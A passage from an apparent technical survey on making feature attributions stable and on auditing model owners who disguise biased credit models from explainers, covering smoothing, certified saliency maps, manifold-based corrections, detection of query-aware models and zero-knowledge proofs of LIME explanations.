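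One could also test the competing explanations and keep the best. Bordt and colleagues think such tests can rule out unreasonable methods but cannot establish which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. Rawal and colleagues are more optimistic. Their test, AXE, finds the real cases most similar to the applicant on the features that an explanation ranks highest. The explanation is good if the model's decisions in those cases predict its decision about the applicant.

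AXE uses only real cases, so a model's behaviour on artificial inputs cannot distort its scores. But it measures whether a feature predicts the model's decision, and a feature can do that even if the model doesn't use it. In the bank's data, the applicants closest in income are also the closest in taxes. An explanation that names only income and one that names only taxes would therefore get the same score, whichever feature the model uses.

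Sarpong and Commey prefer to use several methods in parallel in high-stakes fields such as medicine. Before treating a disagreement as meaningful, they would check that the methods explain the same output, use comparable references and have taken enough samples. Agreement is reassuring only if the methods have different weaknesses, so LIME and SHAP, which both rely on artificial inputs, are a poor pair.

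An auditor can remove the benefit of choosing a convenient explanation by investigating whenever any required method gives a protected feature a high score. A favourable result from one method then can't cancel an unfavourable one from another. This rule produces false alarms, like the scores that Sundararajan and Najmi's conditional method gave to seven features the model never used, so a high score should lead to a direct comparison of the model's outputs for the two genders.

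## Making attributions stable under small input changes

When an outsider tampers with inputs, the owner of an honest model and the people who rely on it both want its attributions to remain stable. Researchers have tried smoothing the explanations, training models to have more stable explanations, and proving limits on how much an attribution can change.

### Smoothing the explanation

Sharp bends in a network's output let an attacker shift the gradient's direction with a tiny change to the input, so Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the bends. Their method, β-smoothing, keeps the original network for predictions and computes the attribution from a copy with the same weights, in which softplus with a low β (about 1 works well) replaces every ReLU.

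SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of the input, does nearly the same thing. For a single unit *g(x)* = relu(*w·x*), Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla g(x-\varepsilon)\big]=\nabla\,\text{softplus}_{\beta/\|w\|}(w\cdot x)$$

for a bell-shaped noise ε that gets narrower as β rises. The slope of the unit is *w* where *w·x* is positive and 0 elsewhere, so its average is *w* times the share of noisy copies on the positive side. For this noise, the share follows an S-shaped curve that is exactly the slope of softplus. The proof covers one layer. In deeper networks, Dombrowski and colleagues only observed that the two methods give similar-looking maps.

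β-smoothing takes less computation than SmoothGrad. It requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, while SmoothGrad requires a separate pass for each noisy copy of the input, typically 10 to 50 copies.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that lowering β restored the original maps of manipulated images for all six attribution methods they tested, and that increasing SmoothGrad's noise had the same effect. This was an easy test because the attack had targeted the unsmoothed maps, so they also attacked the smoothed maps directly, as someone who knew of the defence would. Maps smoothed by either method were about equally robust to these attacks, and substantially more robust than unsmoothed maps. An attacker who knows of the defence therefore has much less control over the map, but may still have some.

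For the network that outputs the larger of its two inputs, changing the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) flips the unsmoothed map from (1, 0) to (0, 1). With smoothing at β = 1, the map changes only slightly, from (0.5025, 0.4975) to (0.4975, 0.5025). The top-ranked feature still changes, so a refusal letter that named only one reason would be as unstable as before.

Whether the smoothed map is less faithful depends on whether faithfulness is measured at the input itself or averaged over its neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey describe the conflict as one between these two kinds of faithfulness. At (1.00, 0.99) the output responds only to the first input, so the smoothed score of one half is wrong for very small changes. But if the first input rises by 0.5, the output rises by 0.5, and if it falls by 0.5, the output falls by 0.01. The average slope over that range is 0.51, very close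 to the smoothed score, so smoothing can leave an attribution faithful on average over the neighbourhood.

Heavy smoothing can ruin the accuracy of the network used to compute attributions, and this is easy to miss. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus in a trained ResNet-50, the maps became perfectly stable, but the altered network's accuracy on ten classes fell from 77 to 10 per cent, which is chance level. Someone using β-smoothing would not see this drop, because the predictions still come from the original network. Users can easily check for the problem by running the smoothed copy on real inputs and counting how often it agrees with the original, since a copy that rarely agrees gives attributions for a different model.

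Other methods have a milder version of the same problem. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that techniques such as Grad-CAM produce smooth maps by in effect explaining a surrogate of the network. They measure the resulting distortion, which they call an "explanation gap".

### Training a steadier model

Changing how the network is trained can remove some of the instability. The obvious method to try is adversarial training, the standard way to keep small perturbations from changing a prediction. For each training example *x*, it searches nearby inputs *x′* for the one with the largest loss ℓ and trains the network on that input.

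Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, explain why this gives only weak control over attributions. They apply integrated gradients to the loss, with *x* as the baseline and *x′* as the input. The scores then add up to ℓ(*x′*) − ℓ(*x*), and adversarial training limits only this total. If one pixel adds 5 to the loss and another takes away 5, the total is 0 and the training has nothing to correct. Chen and colleagues therefore also penalise the sum of the absolute scores, which is 10 in this case:

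$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\max_{x'}\Big[\ell(x')+\lambda\,\|\text{IG}(x,x')\|_1\Big]$$

For one-layer networks, penalising absolute attribution scores is provably equivalent to ordinary adversarial training. This is because the worst perturbation pushes every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so no pixel's contribution cancels another's.

The table shows how the trained networks performed under Ghorbani's attack on integrated gradients. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered pictures, followed by the share of the 100 pixels with the highest attributions (1,000 for flowers) that stayed in that group after the attack.

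| Data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With the attribution penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.2% / 47% | 98.4% / 63% | 98.3% / 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 90.9% / 39% | 85.7% / 46% | 85.4% / 72% |
| German traffic signs | 98.6% / 54% | 97.6% / 69% | 95.7% / 74% |
| Flowers | 86.8% / 8% | 83.8% / 56% | 82.4% / 66% |

The penalty helped on every dataset, with a total accuracy loss of 1 to 5 points, but adversarial training alone produced most of the improvement on the flower dataset. The optimisation was also far from finished. With a simpler version of the penalty on MNIST, the ordinary loss was about 1 at the end of training, while the attribution term was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues suspect numerical problems with the second derivatives that the method needs.

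Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, found almost no benefit from adversarial training alone. On MNIST, the top quarter of pixels in the gradient maps before and after an attack overlapped by 58.5 per cent for an adversarially trained network, against 57.3 per cent for an ordinary one. Two unrelated maps would overlap by 25 per cent. When they instead penalised the squared distance between the maps of the original and the attacked image, the overlap rose above 80 per cent with only a slight loss of accuracy. Their attack was strong, equivalent to changing every pixel by about a third of a standard deviation. They also used gradient maps and a different form of adversarial training, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Both found that training aimed at the attribution works better than training aimed at the prediction.

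In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), adversarial training reduced accuracy from 91 to 81 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 96 to 71 per cent on Imagenette. The saliency maps became sparser and more stable under random noise, but did worse on Agarwal's measure, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output. The worse score may partly be due to a smaller denominator, since the network is trained to keep its outputs steady.

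Bhusal and colleagues then blurred the signals in an early layer of the network during adversarial training. This improved Agarwal's measure, but never to the level of the ordinary network. They also checked faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how fast accuracy fell. Gradient maps from the blurred networks did at least as well as those from the ordinary networks on all three datasets. Integrated gradients did better on two and slightly worse on Fashion-MNIST. In these tests, making attributions more stable reduced accuracy more than it reduced faithfulness.

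In a survey, 65 graduate students who knew computer vision rated attribution maps from 1 to 5 for trust in the classification. The ordinary network's maps averaged 2.0, and those from the blurred, adversarially trained networks averaged 3.1. Yet on both datasets in the survey, the networks the students trusted more were about ten percentage points less accurate.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer a likely reason for the appeal. For a linear classifier with weights *z*, the distance from a picture *x* to the nearest picture with a different label is

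$$\rho(x)=\frac{|x\cdot z|}{\|z\|}$$

which is largest when the weights, and so the saliency map, have the same pattern as the picture. Robust classifiers therefore tend to have maps that look like the input. In deep networks the relation held on average but not for every picture. A map in which the viewer can recognise the dog is pleasant to look at, but the resemblance is partly a by-product of robustness.

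### Curvature penalties and the learning rate

A more direct approach is to penalise steep or sharply bending outputs during training. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several such methods on their Imagenette networks. The "movement" columns show how far their attack turned the gradient map, from 0 (no change) to 2 (the opposite direction).

| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | Movement | ViT-B/16 accuracy | Movement |
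|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation searches for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. The gradient penalty gave the most accurate networks but made training about four times slower. A high learning rate did nearly as well without extra computation.

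A high learning rate leads training to flatter valleys in the loss, because large steps cannot settle in a narrow one. Suppose the loss in one weight is ½λ*w*², where λ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate η multiplies *w* by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 100 and η = 0.01, the factor is 0 and training reaches the bottom in one step. With η = 0.03 the factor is −2, so each step lands twice as far away on the other side, and training leaves the valley and continues until it reaches a flatter one. Flatness in the weights carries over to the inputs because the first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so a small change to either can have the same effect on the rest of the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this link under idealised assumptions, including that training has nearly converged.

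The gains in accuracy should be read cautiously, because the ordinary networks in this comparison had no specially tuned learning rate, and even the best ResNet-50 was well below the 96 per cent that Bhusal's ordinary network reached on the same pictures. Nobody has yet shown that a high learning rate makes the attribution maps of a strong pretrained network more stable.

For attention maps, a high learning rate can backfire because it lets the attention weights concentrate on fewer patches. Mehrpanah and colleagues recovered the benefit by no longer requiring the weights to sum to one, but the result depended heavily on which function they used instead. The modified network also can't reuse weights from pretrained transformers.

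### Proving a limit

Unlike these methods, certified robustness guarantees that no stronger attack will succeed within a stated range of input changes. Levine and colleagues obtained the first such guarantees for saliency maps of full-sized photographs by adapting randomised smoothing, a technique for certifying classifiers.

Their procedure makes many copies of the picture, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, and computes a gradient map for each noisy copy. In each map it marks the highest-scoring pixels, say the top tenth, with 1 and all others with 0. The final score *pᵢ* of pixel *i* is the share of noisy copies in which it was marked 1.

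These shares cannot change abruptly. If an attacker moves the picture by a total (Euclidean) distance of at most ρ, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_i)-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\;\le\;\Phi^{-1}(p_i')\;\le\;\Phi^{-1}(p_i)+\frac{\rho}{\sigma}$$

where *pᵢ′* is the new share and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Moving the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by ρ/σ standard deviations. The share falls most if a flat boundary at right angles to the movement separates the copies in which the pixel ranks high from the others, and the formula describes that worst case.

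With σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, a pixel with a share of 0.80 can fall no lower than 0.755, and one with a share of 0.70 can rise no higher than 0.750, so the first will still rank above the second.

Counting gives a guarantee for the whole map. Suppose the 7th-ranked pixel is guaranteed to stay ahead of the 13th. Then at least seven of the top ten pixels must remain in the top ten. If fewer than seven did, at least four outsiders would have entered, and at least one of them would have originally ranked 14th or lower. But the original top seven all stay ahead of that pixel, so they would also be in the top ten, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than seven remained.

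The shares are estimates, so the guarantee has to allow for sampling error. With 50 noisy copies, a common choice for SmoothGrad, the procedure could certify the order of two pixels in an ordinary photograph only if their shares differed by at least 0.79. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which cuts this minimum gap to about 0.06. Even then, averaging the raw gradient scores gave useless guarantees, probably because most scores are tiny compared with the largest. Averaging the marks of 0 and 1 gave useful guarantees. So did a relaxed version that raised only the top 1 per cent of scores to 1 and kept intermediate values for the rest of the top tenth, though its guarantees were slightly weaker.

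The certified range is small. Levine and colleagues report guarantees for a distance of ρ = 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If a change of that size is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour picture, each value changes by about a fiftieth of one brightness step. Ghorbani's attack may change every value by 8 steps, a distance about 400 times as large.

### Certificates for single pixels

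A guarantee that 60 per cent of the top pixels will stay does not tell a doctor which ones. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They treat attribution as a segmentation task, in which a program assigns every pixel of a picture to a class. Here the classes are "important", for the top *K* per cent of scores, and "not important". A pixel gets a label if it falls in the same class in more than a share τ of the noisy copies. Otherwise the procedure abstains. The label is then safe within a radius of

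$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10. Within that distance, a share of 0.75 cannot fall below 0.5, so the label keeps its majority. This radius is over three times Levine's. If pixel values again run from 0 to 1, it is still only about 1/120 of the reach of Ghorbani's attack.

Anani and colleagues certified twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 pictures and 100 noisy copies of each. Two of the methods did not work on the only transformer among the classifiers. For scores at the level of input pixels, the procedure certified close to 0 per cent of pixels for gradient maps, integrated gradients, Guided Backpropagation and gradients multiplied by the input. It certified the most for RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and averages the effects on the output, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation.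 But RISE uses 6,000 random masks per map, so certifying one picture takes 600,000 runs of the network.

A stricter threshold needs even more samples. With τ = 0.95, the certified share fell to zero for every method, because 100 copies are too few to certify any pixel at that threshold. A pixel whose true chance of getting a label is only 0.95 would still get that label in all 100 copies about 0.6 per cent of the time, which is above the procedure's allowed error rate of 0.1 per cent.

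*Position* (2025), a paper on certified classifiers, points out that randomised smoothing certifies the smoothed model and not the original, up to a confidence level, and only against changes added to the input. The same limits apply to smoothed attribution maps. If a hospital certifies the smoothed map but displays the plain gradient map, the guarantee doesn't cover what the doctor sees. Shifting a scan sideways by a pixel looks trivial, but it can change the input by far more than the certified radius.

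Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid heavy smoothing by guaranteeing stability only with a certain probability. Their technique works with any attribution method and needs relatively few samples, and they found that mild smoothing gives a better balance of accuracy and stability. A probabilistic guarantee is useful against random disturbances, but much less useful against an attacker who looks for the rare exception.

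### Stable maps with nothing in them

The main objection to all this is that a program that highlighted the centre of every picture would earn a certificate of any radius.

When Anani and colleagues computed the maps from the network's last convolutional layer instead of the input, gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation had the highest shares of certified pixels on the convolutional networks. But these maps showed almost the same grid pattern for every picture. The problem showed up in a test that arranged four pictures of different classes in a square and counted how many of the certified important pixels lay in the correct one, where both methods did no better than chance.

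A standard faithfulness test did not detect the problem. When Anani and colleagues deleted the pixels that the grid patterns marked as important, the network's confidence dropped steeply, as it should for a good map. They suspect that the deletions damaged the picture in a way that would have lowered the network's confidence wherever the pixels were.

The certified share can also be high for random maps. If an explainer gave every pixel a random score, each pixel would fall outside the top 10 per cent in nine out of ten noisy copies. That exceeds the threshold of 0.75, so with enough samples the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant, giving a share of 100 per cent. With *K* = 50, it would certify none. Reports should therefore give the share of pixels certified as important separately, as Anani's charts do.

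A stability figure should be reported with at least two other results. One is the accuracy of the network that produced the attribution, which would have shown that the ResNet-50 was performing at chance. The other is a test in which the right answer is known, such as the four-picture square. Chen and colleagues concede that a robust attribution is not necessarily correct, but maintain that nobody can trust a model with brittle attributions. That claim is too strong for uses such as debugging, where brittleness may be the problem the user is trying to find.

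### Certified limits on unwanted features

A certificate says more when it limits the model's behaviour instead of the picture of it. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, train networks not to rely on features that people have marked as irrelevant, such as the bandages in some photographs of skin lesions. An older method, R³, penalises the slope of the output in the marked features at each training example. But the slope can be small there and large a short distance away, so Ghitu and colleagues penalise the worst case over a range:

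$$\mathcal{L}=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon}\big\|m\odot\nabla f(x+m\odot\xi)\big\|$$

The mask *m* is 1 for marked features and 0 for the others, so the search changes only the marked ones.

Finding the exact maximum is infeasible. One version of the method tries random changes, another runs an attack, and a third, Cert-R⁴, calculates a guaranteed upper limit with interval arithmetic. Cert-R⁴ replaces each marked feature with its full range, then calculates a range for every quantity in the network, including the slopes, layer by layer. The resulting limit is never below the true maximum, but it is loose. For example, if *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts 2*a* − *b* between −1 and 2, even if *a* and *b* are always equal and the true range is 0 to 1.

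Each cell below gives the accuracy averaged over groups of cases, then the accuracy for the worst group. The decoy datasets contain artificial clues that cause errors when a model relies on them.

| Data | Ordinary training | R³ | Cert-R⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy digits | 64% / 22% | 92% / 85% | 97% / 95% |
| Decoy skin images | 50% / 48% | 68% / 68% | 78% / 78% |
| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 82% / 52% | 73% / 63% | 85% / 72% |
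| Plants | 71% / 53% | 75% / 65% | 83% / 82% |

Here stability and accuracy improved together, because the features that destabilised the attributions were also the misleading ones. The guarantees were less consistent than the accuracies. On the decoy digits, the average width of the certified range of slopes in the marked features fell from 500 under ordinary training to 0.9. On the skin lesions it was 0.4 under ordinary training and 0.9 with Cert-R⁴, so Cert-R⁴ did not tighten the certificate there. R³ had by far the narrowest range on the skin lesions, at 0.002, but Ghitu and colleagues found that its network was also insensitive to the relevant features and had learned little.

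A certificate of this kind would be useful to the bank. If the slope in gender provably stays between −0.01 and 0.01 as gender varies from −1 to 1, then switching an applicant's gender changes the score by at most 0.02. The proof holds only for the other details on the application as they stand. It does not cover other features from which the model could infer gender, such as the name of a women's college, unless someone has marked those as well.

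Smoothing and certified maps give no such protection against the bank itself, since they assume the model has not been disguised. In the disguised credit model, with weights of 0.9 on gender, 2.1 on income and −5 on taxes, the gradient map is the same for every applicant. Softplus therefore has no bends to smooth, averaging over noise doesn't change the map, and every noisy copy of an applicant's data ranks taxes first. Randomised smoothing would certify taxes as the most important feature at any radius.

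## Explaining models whose owner may be dishonest

The bank can make its credit model's output change as steeply as it likes in a direction along which real applicants don't vary, without changing any decisions. Most defences against a dishonest owner either ignore the model's behaviour away from real data or check whether it differs from its behaviour on real data. Cryptography helps with a different problem, that the owner may not have run the promised explainer on the model it actually uses.

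### Keeping the slopes that follow the data

Anders and colleagues, who devised the credit example, also proposed a correction for gradient maps, which they call tangent-space projection. The tangent space at an input is the flat surface that just touches the data manifold there. It contains the directions in which an input can change slightly and stay realistic. The correction keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in this surface:

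$$\hat\phi(x)=P\,\nabla f(x)$$

Here *P* is the projection onto the tangent space. If two models give the same output for every realistic input, they also have the same slopes along the manifold, so their projected maps are identical.

In the bank's data, the only direction at right angles to the manifold is *n* = (0, 0.4, −1), and the projection of the weights *w* is

$$Pw=w-\frac{w\cdot n}{n\cdot n}\,n$$

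The original weights on gender, income and taxes are 0.9, 0.1 and 0. With these weights, *w·n* is 0.04 and *n·n* is 1.16, so the projection subtracts 0.034*n* and leaves about 0.9, 0.086 and 0.034. The altered weights are 0.9, 2.1 and −5, which give a *w·n* of 5.84, so the projection subtracts 5.034*n* and leaves the same three numbers.

Taxes now get a small score, although the original model does not use them. Along the manifold, each extra unit of income brings 0.4 units of taxes, and the projected scores correctly give the combined effect (0.086 + 0.4 × 0.034 = 0.1). But the split between the two features depends on the units, so here too only the combined effect is informative. If the bank recorded taxes in units a tenth of the size, taxes would equal 4 times income and the projected weights would be 0.006 for income and 0.024 for taxes. For someone with an income of 1, taxes would then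 account for 94 per cent of the combined effect.

Gender keeps the full 0.9 only because no other column carries the same information. If a second column copied gender exactly, each would get 0.45, whichever one the model used. Projection can therefore reveal a perfect proxy for gender, but it can't show which column the model uses.

For images, nobody knows the manifold's formula, so Anders and colleagues had to estimate the tangent space. For the digit and clothing pictures, they fitted a 30-dimensional flat surface through each picture and its nearest neighbours in the training set. In CIFAR-10, even the nearest neighbours are quite different pictures, so this method didn't work. They instead trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture into a short code and rebuild it, and measured how the rebuilt picture moved when the code changed slightly. This took about 48 hours on four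 graphics processors, and they expect the same task to be difficult and need a lot of computation for ImageNet.

The manipulated networks had displayed the number 42 in their ordinary maps. After projection, their maps looked much like those of the original networks, and both sets were less noisy. Anders and colleagues then trained networks to display the number in the projected maps. These maps were only partly resistant, but they were considerably harder to manipulate than the ordinary ones, even when the training put more than twice as much weight on the explanation.

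This is not surprising, because the guarantee requires exact agreement on realistic inputs, and small, rapid variations in the model's function along the manifold could change its slopes there while barely affecting its outputs. The estimated tangent space also depends on the real inputs used to fit it, so an auditor should not let the owner select them.

### Realistic queries for LIME and SHAP

The models that Slack and colleagues built to mislead LIME and SHAP work only if they can distinguish the explainer's queries from real cases. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja therefore replaced the usual queries, which are altered copies of the case being explained, with records from generators trained to imitate real data. The most successful of their three generators builds random decision trees from the training data. To create a record, it follows a path down one of the trees and chooses feature values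 that fit each branch. It then draws values for the remaining features from those of real records at the end of that path.

They also tested what happens when the owner anticipates the defence and trains the model's detector on records from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the protected feature correctly ranked first, for models with one decoy feature.

| Data | Explainer | Usual queries | Generated queries | Generated queries, owner prepared |
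|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 43 | 93 | 20 |
| German Credit | LIME | 0 | 100 | 92 |
| German Credit | SHAP | 10 | 28 | 0 |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 18 | 24 | 0 |

LIME gained the most, probably because it can use each generated record whole. SHAP splices parts of the generated record into the applicant's record, which can make the result unrealistic again. A version of the generator that stayed close to the case being explained raised SHAP's rate on Communities and Crime to 65 per cent, but the rate fell to 2.5 per cent against a prepared owner.

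Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja attribute the failure on the Communities and Crime dataset to its 100 closely related features. Many of them are shares of a population that must add up to one, so if a generator gets the sum even slightly wrong, its samples can be distinguished from real data.

The figure of 20 per cent for SHAP on COMPAS overstates the prepared owner's success. In a related experiment, such a model applied its biased rule to only 43 per cent of defendants. It misclassified the other 57 per cent as artificial inputs, so the decoy determined their output. Realistic queries can therefore force an owner to give up much of the discrimination even when they don't expose it.

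Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that an auditor doesn't need every explanation to be right, since a few that list race are enough to justify a closer look. If each explanation independently had a 20 per cent chance of ranking race first, a set of 20 would have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that did, but if the chance for each were zero, generating more explanations wouldn't help.

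An auditor who tried to detect a disguise by comparing LIME's explanations from the two kinds of query would get false alarms, because the explanations also differ for ordinary models. On COMPAS, the tree-based generator changed LIME's scores for ordinary models by an average of 0.08 to 0.12 per feature, but changed SHAP's by only 0.01 to 0.03.

### Shapley values on the data manifold

SHAP's original definition, which uses conditional averages, also avoids unrealistic queries. It gives what researchers call on-manifold Shapley values. In the census data used in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), for example, it would never combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. The average for a set *S* of known features is

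$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\big]$$

Here *x_S* denotes the applicant's values for the features in *S*, and the average is over the other features among people who share those values.

This defeats the bank's disguise completely. Taxes match income in every input in the average, so the model always applies its biased rule. If half of the applicants at every income level are men, a refused woman gets −0.5 for gender and 0 for both income and taxes.

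The result changes when gender and income are correlated. Suppose half of the applicants have low incomes, and 80 per cent of these are women, while 80 per cent of the high earners are men. The model still uses only gender. Leaving taxes aside, a woman with a low income has these averages:

| What is known about her | Average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| Low income | 0.2 |
| Woman | 0 |
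| Both | 0 |

Income's score is −0.15, the average of its effect when it comes first (0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3) and its effect when it comes after gender (0). Gender gets −0.35, so income receives 30 per cent of the total although the model never uses it. By the same arithmetic, if a bank used only income, gender would get a score of −0.15 for her.

On-manifold Shapley values can even rank an unused feature first. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes an experiment with synthetic data in which the right answer depended on only one of two features, and the model matched it perfectly on the test data. The on-manifold values still ranked the other feature first for more than 30 per cent of the points.

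On-manifold values can therefore help reveal a hidden proxy, but they can't distinguish a model that uses gender from one that uses something correlated with it. Changing the gender on each application and comparing the model's outputs can often show whether the model uses gender itself, provided the altered applications are still realistic.

With many features, few or no real records share a given combination of values, so someone has to train another model to estimate the averages. *Asymmetric Shapley values* mentions two ways to do this, learning the averages directly and generating the missing features. An auditor then has to trust this additional model as well as the explanation.

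### Screening for models that treat queries differently

Carmichael and Scheirer leave the queries as they are and look for signs that the model answers them by a different rule. Their auditor first collects realistic records independently of the owner and notes the model's decisions about them. For any later query, the program finds the nearest of these records and computes

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}}$$

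where *d*_same is the typical distance to neighbours with the same decision as the query, and *d*_other is the typical distance to neighbours with a different one. If the first distance is 1 and the second is 3, the score is 0.75, so the answer fits its surroundings. If the distances are the other way round, the score is 0.25 and the answer is suspicious.

The detection program, CAD-Detect, in effect subtracts the average score of the explainer's queries from the average score of real records that it has held back. A large difference means the model's answers to the queries fit the real cases poorly. The next table gives the differences for models that applied a biased rule openly and for models that disguised it.

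| Data | LIME, open | LIME, disguised | SHAP, open | SHAP, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20–0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12–0.13 |

The screen is much more convincing for SHAP than for LIME. For SHAP, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 caught every disguised model without a false alarm. For LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did, because LIME's queries are so far from real data that even an undisguised model's answers look odd. Carmichael and Scheirer found this narrow range after seeing the results, and an auditor facing a new dataset would not know where it lies.

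The method needs little data. On COMPAS, the scores were almost as accurate with a tenth of the records, and the detection result stabilized after about 1,000 artificial queries.

A companion program, CAD-Defend, repairs the explanation by discarding suspicious queries and generating new ones until it has enough. Carmichael and Scheirer measured the rank correlation between the features a model used and the explainer's ranking. On German Credit with SHAP, the correlation was 0.24 for the open model, 0.12 for the disguised one and 0.27 after the repair. The repair improved the correlation for every disguised model they tested.

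An alarm shows that the model behaves unexpectedly on artificial inputs, but not that anyone intended it. These tests also covered only tabular models that give yes-or-no decisions. For saliency maps, Carmichael and Scheirer cite a study that looked for manipulated Grad-CAM maps by comparing networks with an ensemble of 35 others. It concluded that detection was difficult without domain knowledge.

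### Combining explanations and scoring them

LIME and SHAP fail at different levels of detector accuracy. In August 2025, Chauhan and colleagues tried to exploit this with SHLIME, which multiplies the two methods' scores for each feature. On COMPAS, SHLIME identified race correctly more than 80 per cent of the time until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75. Above that score, its performance declined more gradually than LIME's.

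Multiplying the scores is a poor way to find hidden bias, though, because a feature needs a high score from both methods to rank first. If LIME gives race 0.01 and SHAP gives it 0.40, the product is 0.004. A decoy with scores of 0.40 and 0.10 gets 0.04 and ranks higher, even though SHAP detected the bias. Multiplying also turns two negative scores into a positive one, so the result no longer shows whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant. Investigating whenever either method gives race a high score would avoid both problems.

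The test was also lenient because each model had learned to recognise queries from either LIME or SHAP, but not both. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design an attack against SHLIME itself, which limits what their results can show about its robustness.

AXE, a test by Rawal and colleagues, has stronger results. It judges an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's decisions about similar real cases. In a January 2026 paper, they applied it to ten combinations of dataset and disguised model, again with COMPAS, German Credit, and Communities and Crime. They wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming one feature as the only important one. In all ten combinations, AXE gave the highest score to the explanation that named the protected feature. Those explanations scored at least 0.955 out of 1, and no other scored above 0.793.

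Two older tests did much worse. One alters the features that the explanation marks as important and measures how much the output changes. It failed in three of the ten combinations. The other alters the unimportant features instead, and it failed in seven. Both tests query the model on artificial inputs, so the disguise worked against them as it did against LIME and SHAP.

AXE's perfect record comes from an easy test, in which each model relied almost entirely on one protected feature. Suppose a model relies mainly on income but approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. If the two groups are equally large, gender alone correctly predicts 60 per cent of its decisions. An explanation that named only income could score higher, perhaps deservedly, and the auditor would miss the gap in approval rates. AXE also compares only the explanations it receives, so the auditor has to think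 to include one that names gender.

### Proving that the owner ran the promised explainer

All these methods assume that the auditor can query the model the bank really uses. A customer who receives a refusal letter can't check whether the explanation comes from that model. The bank could make the decision with one model and explain it with another, change the explainer's settings from customer to customer, or invent the attribution scores.

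*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a short string that the bank computes from the model's weights and publishes in advance. Nobody can recover the weights from the string, and the bank can't later find different weights that match it. The bank can also commit to the explainer's settings or publish them. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which the bank sends with each decision to show that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed weights.

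The explainer is LIME, and the proof covers each of its steps:

- **Sampling.** The bank commits to one random number and the customer sends another. Their sum determines the altered copies, so neither side can choose convenient ones.
- **Predictions.** The bank proves that the committed model gave the stated answer for every altered copy.
- **Weighting.** In versions of LIME that give closer copies more weight, the bank proves that it took the weights from a fixed table.
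- **Fitting.** The bank proves that the linear model fits the answers almost as well as possible.

The last step uses a shortcut. Finding the best linear model inside a proof would be slow, but checking a finished one is much easier. Every fitting problem of this kind has a companion problem whose value *g* can never exceed the smallest possible loss *ℓ(w\*)*. For any fitted weights *w*,

$$\ell(w)-\ell(w^*)\;\le\;\ell(w)-g$$

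If the bank's model has a loss of 10.02 and the bank can show a companion value of 10.00, the model's loss is within 0.02 of the lowest possible. The customer doesn't need to know that minimum to verify this.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on three credit and income datasets, with 300 altered copies per explanation. For neural networks, producing a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Checking it took at most about 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. The version they recommend needed 1.2 minutes per proof, so explaining 1,000 refusals would take such a server about 20 hours.

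They also tried a version that first searches for the nearest point at which the decision changes and explains the model there. This helps applicants far from the cut-off, because all the altered copies near them would get the same decision and LIME would have nothing to explain. With this version, producing a proof took almost 5 minutes and checking it took 0.3 seconds.

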